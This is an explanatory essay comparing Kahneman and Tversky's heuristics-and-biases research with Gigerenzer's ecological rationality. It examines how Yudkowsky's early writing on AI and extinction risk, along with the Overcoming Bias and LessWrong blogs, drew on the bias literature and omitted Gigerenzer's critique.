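# Ecological rationality and the psychology behind early AI risk arguments

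## What do the two schools of judgment research disagree about?

A heuristic is a rule for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. Two rival research programmes in psychology study how people use heuristics. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the heuristics-and-biases programme in the early 1970s. Its researchers infer heuristics from the errors they produce, and define a bias as a systematic departure from a stated norm, such as a law of probability. Gerd Gigerenzer has led the other programme since the 1990s. It studies ecological rationality, which is the fit between a heuristic and the structure of the environment where people use it. Its researchers argue that many supposed biases serve people well outside the laboratory.

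The dispute is relevant to the history of thinking about artificial intelligence. Warnings that advanced AI could endanger humanity are older than either research programme, but in the 2000s a new group of writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, took up the argument and drew their account of the human mind from Tversky and Kahneman. Whether Gigerenzer's account would have led them to different conclusions depends on how much the two accounts differ, and the participants in the dispute disagree about that.

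### Inferring a shortcut from a mistake

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) begins by comparing judgments of probability to judgments of distance. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This rule has some validity, because distant objects do look blurrier, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on clear days. Researchers can infer the rule from this pattern of errors, and Tversky and Kahneman proposed to find the rules behind judgments of probability in the same way.

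In one experiment they showed people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group heard that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other group heard the reverse, and everyone estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. The norm here was Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

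odds after the sketch = odds before the sketch × strength of the evidence

Both groups read the same sketches, so the strength of the evidence cancels out and their odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44. Instead, the groups gave essentially the same answers. They did use the proportions when asked about a person with no sketch, answering 0.7 and 0.3. But after reading a sketch of "Dick" that contained nothing relevant to his profession, both groups answered 0.5.

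Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging by representativeness, or how closely the person resembled the stereotype of an engineer. Resemblance does not depend on how many engineers are in the pool, so anyone who judges probability by resemblance will neglect the base rate, the proportion of engineers in the pool. The same article described two more heuristics: availability, or judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and anchoring, or adjusting an estimate from some starting value. Tversky and Kahneman called these heuristics "quite useful", though most of the article is about the errors they cause.

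The philosopher Edward Stein called this standard the Standard Picture. Samuels, Stich and Bishop explain in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that, on this view, reasoning well means following principles derived from logic, probability theory and decision theory. Under this standard, when intuition conflicts with those principles, the intuition is wrong.

### Simon's scissors

Gigerenzer's school descends from a different critic of perfect rationality, Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has clear and voluminous knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and enough skill in computation to find the best course open to him. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he contrasted this "omniscient" rationality with his own theory of bounded rationality, which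 makes only modest demands on people's knowledge and computing power. Economists who adopt Simon's theory have to observe how people decide, because they can no longer predict behaviour from a description of the environment alone, as they could if everyone were perfectly rational.

Such agents often satisfice, meaning they search through the options and take the first that meets their aspiration level, as a house seller might accept the first offer above a certain price. Simon saw two ways to cope when the best option can't be computed. One is to simplify the problem until it has a computable optimum, though that optimum applies only to the simplified world. The other is to keep more of the real world in the model and settle for a decision that is good enough and takes reasonable effort to reach.

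The term "bounded rationality" soon came to mean other things. Simon noted that the economist Gary Becker counted any departure from utility maximisation as irrational, which included bounded rationality. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, a memoir of the dispute, complains that economists turned Simon's term into optimisation under constraints, while psychologists who study bias turned it into a word for irrationality. He introduced "ecological rationality" to avoid both meanings. He kept Simon's image of a pair of scissors, whose blades are the structure of the task and the computational abilities of the actor. Understanding behaviour requires studying both together.

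Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, turn this into a norm. They judge a strategy by its real-world accuracy, speed or economy of information, and they ask in which environments it succeeds. Their opening example is the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N funds. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method that weighs expected return against risk, yet he used 1/N for his own retirement savings. Gigerenzer and Sturm report that DeMiguel and colleagues compared 1/N with Markowitz's method and 13 other optimising policies. The optimising policies estimated their parameters from ten years of stock data, while 1/N ignores past data, yet none of them consistently earned better returns than 1/N. With 50 funds, Markowitz's method would need about 500 years of data to outperform 1/N. It would win if its parameter estimates were perfect, so how well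 a rule performs depends on the environment in which it is used.

### Which norm applies?

Gigerenzer had been attacking the heuristics-and-biases programme for several years when its founders, Kahneman and Tversky (1996), replied in *Psychological Review*. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, they accused him of refuting a caricature of their work. Gigerenzer (1996) responded in the same issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, arguing that they had misunderstood what he was criticizing. The exchange involves three disputes, which are easier to assess separately.

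The dispute over norms centres on the Linda problem. People read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% choose the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this answer breaks the conjunction rule, under which A and B together can never be more probable than A alone.

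Gigerenzer denied that this is an error, for two reasons. First, frequentist statisticians define probability as relative frequency in a long run of cases, so for them the laws of probability do not apply to one woman's occupation. Second, he objected that the experimenters chose a rule and then filled in the content, as though content made no difference. People who hear the question have to work out what "probable" and "and" mean in it. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives "plausible" as one sense of "probable". In several studies, between 20 and 50% of participants seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not an active feminist. If they read it that way, they break no rule of probability by preferring the longer description.

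Kahneman and Tversky called the frequentist argument "normative agnosticism". Under it, they objected, a speaker who gives a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its opposite makes no mistake. They added that the conjunction rule requires only a judgment of which event is more likely, not numbers, and that most people accept that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Gigerenzer countered that if the person is a patient on the verge of death, a sensible listener would take the question to mean "this week, or during the rest of the year?" This example supports his argument about wording but not his argument about single events.

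Samuels, Stich and Bishop object that if a question about a single event has no meaning, the right response is "Huh?", yet people answer such questions readily and with systematic preferences.

Kahneman and Tversky had better evidence in people's bets. Most subjects preferred to bet on Linda's being a feminist bank teller, and most also broke the conjunction rule in a dice game for real money. The dice game result, at least, is hard to explain by how subjects understood the word "probable". Gigerenzer answered that these violations, too, largely disappear when the question asks for frequencies. That shows how to prevent the mistake, but the original answers were still wrong. The frequentist objection also applies to only a minority of the biases in Kahneman and Tversky's 1974 article, two of twelve by their count and five of thirteen by Gigerenzer's. Only the argument about content has some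 force, and it has to be made problem by problem. Collins, an outsider who goes through the exchange point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, comes to much the same view, that the norms are blind to content in particular examples but not in general.

### Is representativeness a testable model?

Gigerenzer argued that the heuristics themselves explain both too little and too much. Nobody had specified when people use representativeness or what steps they follow, yet some heuristic could be found to fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers could attribute neglect of base rates to representativeness and excessive weight on them to anchoring. He compared such labels to Molière's doctor, who explains that opium makes people sleepy because of its dormitive properties. Gigerenzer wanted algorithms with stated steps that yield falsifiable predictions. His group was building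 such algorithms, including take-the-best, which decides between two objects using the most valid cue that distinguishes them.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness without defining it beforehand, and pointed to experiments with three groups. The first group read a description of a person and ranked a list of occupations by how well the person resembled the typical member of each. The second read the same description and ranked the occupations by probability. The third saw no description and ranked the occupations by how common they were. The rankings by resemblance and by probability were nearly identical, and the probability rankings did not shift towards the base rates even when subjects heard that such descriptions predict poorly. Kahneman and Tversky answered the objection that their account lacked detail by arguing that the Gestalt psychologists'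 rules of visual grouping had proved valuable without specifying how people would group every display.

Both sides are partly right. The ranking experiments could have contradicted the claim that people judge probability by resemblance in tasks of this kind, so the claim is testable, and the results supported it. But it doesn't let researchers predict, before an experiment, whether people facing a new problem will use resemblance, an anchor or a correct rule. As of 2024, Gigerenzer still found the process behind these heuristics nebulous. Collins, who disagrees with him on most other points, thinks this is his strongest argument.

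### Do the errors vanish in other formats?

In his 1991 article "How to make cognitive illusions disappear", Gigerenzer proposed asking about frequencies instead of probabilities. In the Linda problem, this means asking how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. The error rate then falls from about 85% to 20% or less.

Kahneman and Tversky accepted the effect, which they had reported themselves in 1983, but disputed the explanation. In a question about a health survey, 65% of their subjects had broken the conjunction rule when they estimated percentages, 25% when they estimated numbers of people, and 11% when the order of the questions was also reversed. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting people makes it easy to see that one set lies inside another, so they predicted that the benefit would shrink if nobody saw both questions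 together. To test this, they told Stanford students that 1,000 women fitted Linda's description and asked how many held various jobs. Of the 36 students who estimated both the bank tellers and the feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. But the 33 who estimated only the bank tellers gave a median answer in the range 13–20, while the 31 who estimated only the feminist bank tellers gave a median answer of "more than 50".

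Gigerenzer objected that no individual in the separate groups had contradicted himself. Kahneman and Tversky replied that, by that logic, a clinical trial could never show that one drug works better than another, because no patient takes both. Kahneman and Tversky have the stronger argument here. People who thought in frequencies were still estimating by resemblance, whatever one calls the result.

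Saying that overconfidence "disappears" can be misleading, because the error may change direction instead. In a study by the psychologist May, students answered 72% of the questions correctly and reported an average confidence of 81% in their individual answers, but when asked how many they had got right, they estimated 63%.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides nearly agreed on the facts. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that stating problems in frequencies sometimes reduces some errors. Gigerenzer wrote that there was "no doubt" that frequency judgments can fail, and that the interesting question was why. His answer was that Bayesian reasoning takes fewer mental steps with natural frequencies, the counts people get by observing cases one by one.

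### How much of the dispute is real?

The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop thought that most of the disagreement was not real. They distinguished each side's core claims from its rhetorical flourishes. Core claims are central to the programme, have some evidence behind them, and are ones its advocates still make when they are being careful. Flourishes meet none of these conditions. The core claims of the heuristics-and-biases programme are that many judgments about probability depart from appropriate norms, and that heuristics such as representativeness explain many of the departures. The core claims of the other side, which they call evolutionary psychology and take to include Gigerenzer, are that many judgments accord with the norms, and that evolved mechanisms explain many of these successes. Both sets of claims can be true, because many judgments can depart from the norms while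 many others accord with them. The two sides conflict only if one takes literally the heuristics-and-biases flourish that untutored people have nothing but defective heuristics, or the evolutionary psychologists' flourish that worries about systematic irrationality are unfounded.

Samuels and colleagues' best argument concerns Gigerenzer's efforts to improve reasoning. He teaches doctors to convert probabilities into frequencies so that they will diagnose more accurately, which makes sense only if they were getting something wrong before. As Samuels and colleagues put it, "If it ain't broken you can't *fix* it". Gigerenzer also measures the improvement against Bayes' rule, the same standard that Tversky and Kahneman used.

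They then checked whether the schools disagree about judgments, or about the mechanisms that produce them, under each of four standards: the Standard Picture, accuracy on the kind of information for which a mechanism evolved, accuracy on the information it processes today, and the best performance possible within its constraints. They found no disagreement in any of these cases. In some cases this is rather weak evidence of consensus. For example, the heuristics-and-biases researchers had said nothing about how mechanisms perform on the information for which they evolved.

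Of the disputes of 1996, only the one about formats goes away. The two schools still disagree about three questions that Samuels and colleagues left unresolved: whether probability theory gives a single correct answer to word problems like the one about engineers and lawyers, whether heuristics such as representativeness are adequate explanations, and whether probabilities apply to single events.

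Gigerenzer was not persuaded. In his memoir he writes that the philosophers took the argument to be about whether the glass of rationality is half full or half empty, when it was about what is in the glass. This is a little unfair to their paper, because two of the three disagreements it leaves unresolved concern norms. But he has noticed a real gap in it. Showing that the two sides agree under each standard separately does not settle which standard should prevail when the standards conflict.

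### Coherence and accuracy

Coherence and accuracy are the standards that most often lead to different assessments of the same judgment. Coherence is the consistency of a person's beliefs or choices with one another under the axioms of logic, probability or utility theory. Accuracy is their agreement with what happens in the world. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 100% chance of rain and a 0% chance of a dry day every evening is coherent but nearly always wrong. Someone who ranks the two statements about Linda in the order that probability theory rules out may still be good at guessing people's occupations.

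Gigerenzer accepts coherence as a standard of rationality only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence of each action. Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply his theory of rational choice outside them. In larger worlds, Gigerenzer thinks a strategy should be judged by its results, and the results of incoherence do not look alarming. In theory, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying to swap one for another until the money runs out. Gigerenzer, Arkes and Hertwig found over 100 studies that reported such circular preferences, but no evidence in them that anyone had lost money this way. A search of more than a thousand articles on other violations of coherence also turned up no evidence of such losses.

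That is a good reason to doubt that incoherence ruins people, but a weaker reason to think it harmless. An experimenter who records only an inconsistent answer doesn't learn how much harm the inconsistency does. The dice game is evidence that incoherence can do harm, because people bet real money on the less likely outcome.

Each school also uses both standards. Kahneman and Tversky described their norms as "eclectic and often objective", and many of their experiments compare estimates with measured quantities. If a surgeon's patients recover 75% of the time when he is 99% confident that they will, he fails a test of accuracy. Gigerenzer counts agreement with Bayes' rule as a success in his studies of frequencies. The schools disagree about which standard takes priority. When a rule of thumb predicts well but violates an axiom, Gigerenzer sees no defect in the person who uses it, while a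 defender of the Standard Picture does.

However, judging by results requires a record of them, preferably a long one. Kahneman and Tversky insisted that many of the decisions that matter most to people, such as whether to have an operation or go to court, depend on events that are unique to the person deciding. Without a series of comparable past cases, nobody can score a judgment for accuracy before acting on it, though anyone can still check whether it is consistent with the person's other beliefs.

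## Why did early AI risk writers build on heuristics and biases?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases. People worried about extinction in the 2000s could still ask how far to trust human judgment about it, and the heuristics-and-biases programme had produced three decades of experiments on how judgment fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, applied this research to extinction risk in a book chapter he began circulating in 2006.

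### From a web page to a book chapter

Yudkowsky came across the programme by accident. Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* that he found a web page, made from a slide presentation on behavioural economics, that mentioned a few of the results without references. He was so startled that he wrote to ask the author whether the experiment was real, and the author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Yudkowsky also knew of their 1982 collection, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, but had decided to do without anything that wasn't online, until an exasperated acquaintance bought him the book.

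By then Yudkowsky already thought of himself as a Bayesian, because of an argument over a puzzle. A mathematician says she has two children and at least one is a boy, and the puzzle asks for the probability that both are boys. The usual answer is 1/3, because three of the four equally likely families include a boy, and only one of those three has two. Yudkowsky answered 1/2. He reasoned that a mother of two boys could only have said "at least one is a boy", while a mother of one of each could have said either "boy" or "girl", so she had half the chance of mentioning a boy. Two boys (¼ × 1) and one of each (½ × ½) are then equally likely. When he was told that orthodox statisticians reject this reasoning, he asked how non-Bayesian statistics could exist.

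In June 2006 Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists the drafts of two chapters, one about AI and the other about cognitive biases. They were for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Nick Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. In the email, *Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky advised anyone who planned to read both chapters to start with the one on biases.

### Why people do not act on extinction risks

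People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why, if some threat to humanity's existence was real, so few people were doing anything about it. Nearly every bias in his chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) is a possible answer.

Several of the biases could make extinction seem less likely than it is. Yudkowsky starts with availability. In one study, people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease does, though disease kills about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with selective reporting of deaths in two newspapers. People living on flood plains refuse even heavily subsidised insurance, apparently because they treat the worst flood in recent memory as the worst possible. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of an extinction because nobody remembers one.

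But the study of causes of death also found that people *over*estimate deaths from rare causes, and films have made the end of the world easy to imagine. Availability could therefore push the estimate either way, which weakens this inference. Gigerenzer had complained about this kind of vagueness.

The argument from hindsight bias is more specific. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, subjects judged whether a city was negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge. Negligence was defined as ignoring a foreseeable flood risk above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, and a warning about hindsight bias made no difference (56%). Yudkowsky concludes that people who find past disasters obvious in retrospect will underestimate both future surprises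 and the cost of preventing them. They also learn overly narrow lessons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US authorities banned box-cutters from aircraft, when the broader lesson was to prepare for the unanticipated.

Yudkowsky uses the conjunction fallacy to argue against trusting detailed reassurances. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group rated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave higher figures, though the second event is a special case of the first. In the same way, an assurance that nanotechnology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E sounds more convincing with each added reason, even if the failure of any one would be fatal.

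Yudkowsky adds that people overestimate the chance that many likely things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. If seven independent events each have a probability of 90%, the probability that all of them happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If each has a probability of 10%, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Extinction is like the second case, because any one of several causes would be enough. The arithmetic is sound, but the total depends on the size of the separate risks, which can't be estimated from psychology. Detailed stories of doom are like the first case, because every part has to happen. Yudkowsky admits he told some himself, including a dated forecast of AI that he later called gibberish.

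Overconfidence matters mainly as a reason to distrust experts who call a catastrophe impossible. Subjects gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answers to factual questions, but 42.6% of the answers fell outside them. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert puts the odds against a disaster at a million to one without actuarial data or a well-confirmed model, the real odds are probably more like 20 to 1.

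Other biases could leave people unmoved by a danger they acknowledge. Three groups said they would pay, on average, $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, from drowning in oil ponds. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the number of deaths raised the amount people would pay only fourfold. Yudkowsky expects a similarly weak response when a risk grows from ten million deaths to a hundred million.

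The affect heuristic, or judging by an overall good or bad feeling, bears most directly on AI. When experimenters gave people information that raised their opinion of a technology's benefits, their estimate of its risks fell, though the information was logically irrelevant to the risks. Yudkowsky offers himself as an example. He expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and for years it gave him "not the least anxiety". After he worked through the problems in detail, his estimate of the benefits stayed much the same, but he now worried most about the most powerful technologies.

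Yudkowsky also blames fiction for distorting people's judgment. In Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment, a number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Yudkowsky suggests that a whole film could have a much larger effect than an irrelevant number. He had noticed journalists citing the *Terminator* films as though they were historical cases.

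The last explanation comes from social psychology. When smoke seeped into a room, 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Each person looks to the others for signs of alarm and sees them looking calm. Yudkowsky tells readers who ask why nobody else is responding to an existential risk that they, too, may be judging the danger by how calm others look.

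The explanation's weakness is that it relies on studies of how people respond to floods, threats to birds, and smoke. Yudkowsky acknowledges that there were not yet any experiments on the psychology of existential risk. The biases also don't show that people who ignored the risk were wrong to do so, because some of them may have examined the arguments and found them poor.

### What Yudkowsky left out

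The chapter's long reference list has no entry for Gigerenzer or Simon. It also omits Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who tried to work out what the two schools disagreed about. For further reading, Yudkowsky recommends a textbook by Robyn Dawes and three collections of papers co-edited by Kahneman. He expects some readers to suspect that the experiments were badly designed, and assures them that researchers had already tried "the obvious manipulations" and found the results robust.

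He backs this up for some of the biases, citing studies in which payment, explicit warnings and realistic settings did little or nothing to reduce anchoring. He also considers whether subjects in the Linda problem take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which was one of Gigerenzer's objections. He answers it with the dice game, which is probably the best evidence available.

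Yudkowsky doesn't mention the manipulation at the centre of the dispute, which was to ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Samuels and colleagues report that Gigerenzer called illusions that can be removed this way "evitable". Tversky and Kahneman reported the effect themselves in the 1983 article from which Yudkowsky took the dice game. He also uses the method when he asks the reader to imagine 1,000 women and see that more of them must be bank tellers than feminist bank tellers. He probably knew about the effect, since he had taught Bayes' rule with natural frequencies in 2003. He says he lacked the space to discuss the experimental evidence, and that may be the only reason he left it out.

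The omission does little harm to his argument about forecasts, because the analysts at the congress were in separate groups, and Kahneman and Tversky had found that frequencies did not help when each person saw only one of the two descriptions. It does more harm to his general picture of the mind. Yudkowsky writes that heuristics "quickly return good approximate answers in many cases", but nearly all his examples are of bad answers. He comes close to Gigerenzer's view once, when he notes that there were no moving pictures in the ancestral environment, so people could believe what they saw with their own eyes. Here he treats the error as a sound habit in an unfamiliar environment, but he doesn't ask how many of the other biases have the same explanation.

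This mattered because people used the chapter as an introduction to the whole field. Yudkowsky had recommended it to anyone new to the experiments. In a 2007 post titled *Heuristics and Biases: An Excellent Introduction*, a blogger summarised the draft and called it the best discussion of the subject he had read.

### A warning about accusing others of bias

Yudkowsky thought that learning about heuristics and biases could make people worse at reasoning. He cited Taber and Lodge's study of political arguments, which found that knowledgeable people were more prone to bias than ignorant ones because they were better equipped to argue against evidence they disliked. He warned that he might have harmed readers by teaching them another bias to accuse their opponents of.

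Yudkowsky returns to this point near the end, arguing that anyone who thinks an opponent has made a psychological error should first refute the opponent's factual claims. If those claims are right, he says, the psychology is irrelevant. For example, the journalist Joel Garreau seemed to find a gradual rise in machine intelligence a more mature idea than a sudden one. Yudkowsky replies that whether the rise would be gradual or sudden is a technical question, which psychologising cannot settle. By the same rule, his own list of reasons for public indifference is not evidence that the danger is real.

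The economist Robin Hanson had a similar worry. In a passage that Econlib (2007) quoted, he wrote that each side in a controversy needs a theory of why the other side is biased, and that people are not critical enough of such theories.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, sponsored it. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a blog post from the week of the launch, lists Bostrom among the founders. In the blog's founding statement, Hanson wrote that people are prone to overconfidence, wishful thinking and the belief that they have already corrected for these faults. He proposed that contributors spend a little less effort on particular topics and more on becoming less biased in general.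 The picture at the top of the blog showed Ulysses tied to the mast. In a comment on Midas Oracle's post about the launch, Hanson explained that the crew had plugged their ears against the Sirens' "severely biased" song.

The contributors soon had trouble defining bias. In *What's a bias, again?* (2006), Yudkowsky defined cognitive biases as obstacles to truth that come from "the shape of our own mental machinery", as opposed to the cost of information or limited computing power. He granted that the availability heuristic is useful even though it causes errors. A commenter asked whether there was any clear difference between the shape of a mind's machinery and its limited computing power. This question was close to Simon's concerns. If people use a shortcut because the full calculation is beyond them, the resulting error comes from both the shape of their mental machinery and their limited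 computing power.

Hanson and Bostrom shared the idea that systematic error distorts thinking about the future, but Yudkowsky was the one who built his case on Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Hanson's home page lists self-deception in disagreement and ways of eliciting probabilities among his research topics, and he wanted the blog to cover statistical tools and social institutions as well as psychology. Bostrom had proposed a bias of his own in 2001, the "good-story bias", a tendency to find a scenario plausible because it would make a good story. Yudkowsky cites it in his discussion of fiction.

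Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009, and his posts from Overcoming Bias were its first content. The EA Forum's history of the site quotes its description as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Overcoming Bias' *About* page records that Hanson kept the older blog as his own.

### Why this psychology?

Yudkowsky gives one reason in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, where he writes that seeing the heuristics and biases programme treat Bayes' rule as the "gold standard" helped move his thinking forward. The larger change came from a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who presented probability theory as laws that nobody can break without falling into paradox. Yudkowsky had been looking for a standard that strict for designing a safe AI. His website presents probability theory and decision theory as the mathematics of good thinking, and research on biases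 as evidence of how people actually think.

These commitments may have put Yudkowsky off Gigerenzer, but this too is an inference, since he doesn't discuss Gigerenzer in the chapter. Still, human extinction is a single event, so anyone who accepted Gigerenzer's frequentist argument about the Linda problem would have had to stop talking about its probability. Gigerenzer's other argument, that the right answer depends on what a speaker can be taken to mean, should have appealed to Yudkowsky more, because he had solved the puzzle of the two children by asking why the mathematician said what she did.

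The need to explain public indifference is also well documented. The chapter lists biases to explain it, and in 2011 Yudkowsky said the same need had shaped his later writing. After failing for years to get other people involved in his work on AI, he had gone back to explaining the basics. He said his cause could not compete with a charity for sick kittens unless the audience had heard of things like scope insensitivity and the affect heuristic. Research on when heuristics succeed would have been less useful to him, since he needed to explain a failure.

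The founders of Overcoming Bias also hoped to improve themselves. According to a blog passage quoted by nameandnature (2008), people who know the common patterns of error might be able to "work around them", or build institutions that make groups smarter. The experiments gave this hope only modest support. In one that Yudkowsky describes, subjects received feedback and a long explanation of calibration. The share of true answers outside their 98% ranges then fell from 34% to 19%, still far above the correct 2%. Gigerenzer's frequency formats had a larger effect on the Linda problem, but the chapter doesn't mention them, as one would expect it to if self-improvement had been the main motive.

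The experiments themselves very likely appealed to early AI risk writers, though this is an inference. One result startled Yudkowsky so much that he wrote to a stranger, and he opens several sections of the chapter by giving readers a problem to try before explaining how most people get it wrong.

There is less evidence that prestige played a part. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and *Reason and Rationality*, by Samuels, Stich and Faucher, calls the programme "enormously influential" in fields from economics to medicine. But Yudkowsky never mentions Kahneman's prize in the chapter. The only Nobel prize winners he identifies there are two founders of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost more than $500 million in one day in 1998. The programme's spread into economics did help in one way, because the web page that first caught his attention was an introduction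 to behavioural economics. He doesn't say when he found it, so it may have been before the prize.

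## How can a rule that ignores information predict better than one that uses it all?

The experiments that startled Yudkowsky compared people's answers with the laws of probability. Gigerenzer's group instead tested how accurate simple rules are at guessing facts about the world, comparing its algorithms with standard statistical methods. The group was surprised to find that rules that ignored most of the data often did as well as methods that used all of it, and sometimes better.

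### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, set out a rule for questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know has to rely on cues, which are facts that tend to go with size, such as having a football team in the top league. Each cue has a validity:

validity = correct inferences from the cue ÷ all inferences the cue allows

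A cue allows an inference only when one city has the feature and the other lacks it. When only one of two large German cities had a top-league team, that city was the larger 87% of the time, so this cue has a validity of 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1, but it separates only 2% of pairs, because only Berlin is the capital.

Take-the-best uses the cues as follows:

1. Search through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
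2. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Decide that the city with the cue is the larger. If no cue separates the two, guess.

The 1996 version begins with the recognition heuristic, so a person who has heard of only one of the cities chooses it without looking at the other cues.

Suppose someone who knows both cities uses the facts in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data to judge whether Cologne or Düsseldorf is larger. The first two cues don't distinguish them, because neither city was the national capital (validity 1) and both had once been exposition sites (0.91). Cologne had a top-league team and Düsseldorf did not (0.87), so the search stops there and the answer is Cologne. This is correct, since Cologne had 953,551 inhabitants and Düsseldorf 575,794. The search never reaches the fact that Düsseldorf is a state capital (0.77), which favours Düsseldorf. Someone who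 counted all nine cues would find five in favour of each city and have to guess.

The same three cues give the wrong answer for Essen and Dortmund. Only Dortmund had a top-league team, but Essen was larger by about 28,000 people.

Take-the-best never adds up evidence, so later cues can't outweigh the first one that separates the cities, however many disagree with it. Variants of the rule can even rank city A above B, B above C, and C above A. The decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa had dismissed this kind of procedure as "naively simple" and expected it to fail most tests of reasonableness, but they did not report any such test.

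### The contest over German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran such a test on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. They asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that would beat take-the-best, and simulated five of the suggestions. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city, and weighted tallying first multiplies each cue by its validity. Two linear models do the same but also subtract points for cues that a city lacks. Multiple regression, the standard tool of social science, weights each cue to allow for its overlap with the others.

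The simulated people recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities, and knew anywhere from none to all of the cue values for the cities they recognised. To make their ignorance realistic, Gigerenzer and Goldstein surveyed 26 undergraduates in Chicago. When the students recognised only one of two cities, it was the larger one about 80% of the time, so the simulation used the same accuracy for recognition.

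Across all levels of knowledge, take-the-best and weighted tallying averaged 65.8% correct choices, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. The two linear models averaged about 62%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information, less than a third of what was available.

Recognising fewer cities could even make someone more accurate. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use recognition in about half the pairs, and is right in 80% of those. They guess on the rest, so their overall score is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else about them has to guess every time, and scores 50%.

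This result is weaker evidence for take-the-best than it may seem. The two linear models did badly because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of, and when Gigerenzer and Goldstein made them follow the recognition heuristic, the gap disappeared. A rule called Minimalist, which checks the cues in random order, still scored 64.7%. If random ordering lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, the task does not separate good methods from mediocre ones very well.

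A more serious problem is that none of the methods had to predict anything new. Regression calculated its weights from the real populations of all 83 cities, then used them to compare those same cities.

### Fitting and predicting

A method can match known cases closely and still predict badly. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to samples of 30 observations. The higher a polynomial's degree, the more bends its curve can have. Each increase in degree brought the curve closer to the sample, but the error in predicting new observations was lowest at degree 4 and rose after that. The more flexible curves were overfitting, meaning they followed chance variation in the sample as well as the seasons.

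The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers fit a method to one part of the data and score it on the rest. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein did this in 1999 with 20 sets of real data, on subjects that included house prices, school dropout rates and how long mammals sleep. Half of the data sets came from a textbook on regression. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

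| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the cases it had already seen, but it lost nine points on new ones, while take-the-best lost four and did better there. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences at the time to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would win.

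Critics then compared take-the-best with stronger methods on the German cities, including a neural network and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. However, the critics had scored each method on all the cities, including the ones it had learned from, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton repeated the test with cross-validation, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size. He found similar results in most of the 20 data sets from 1999.

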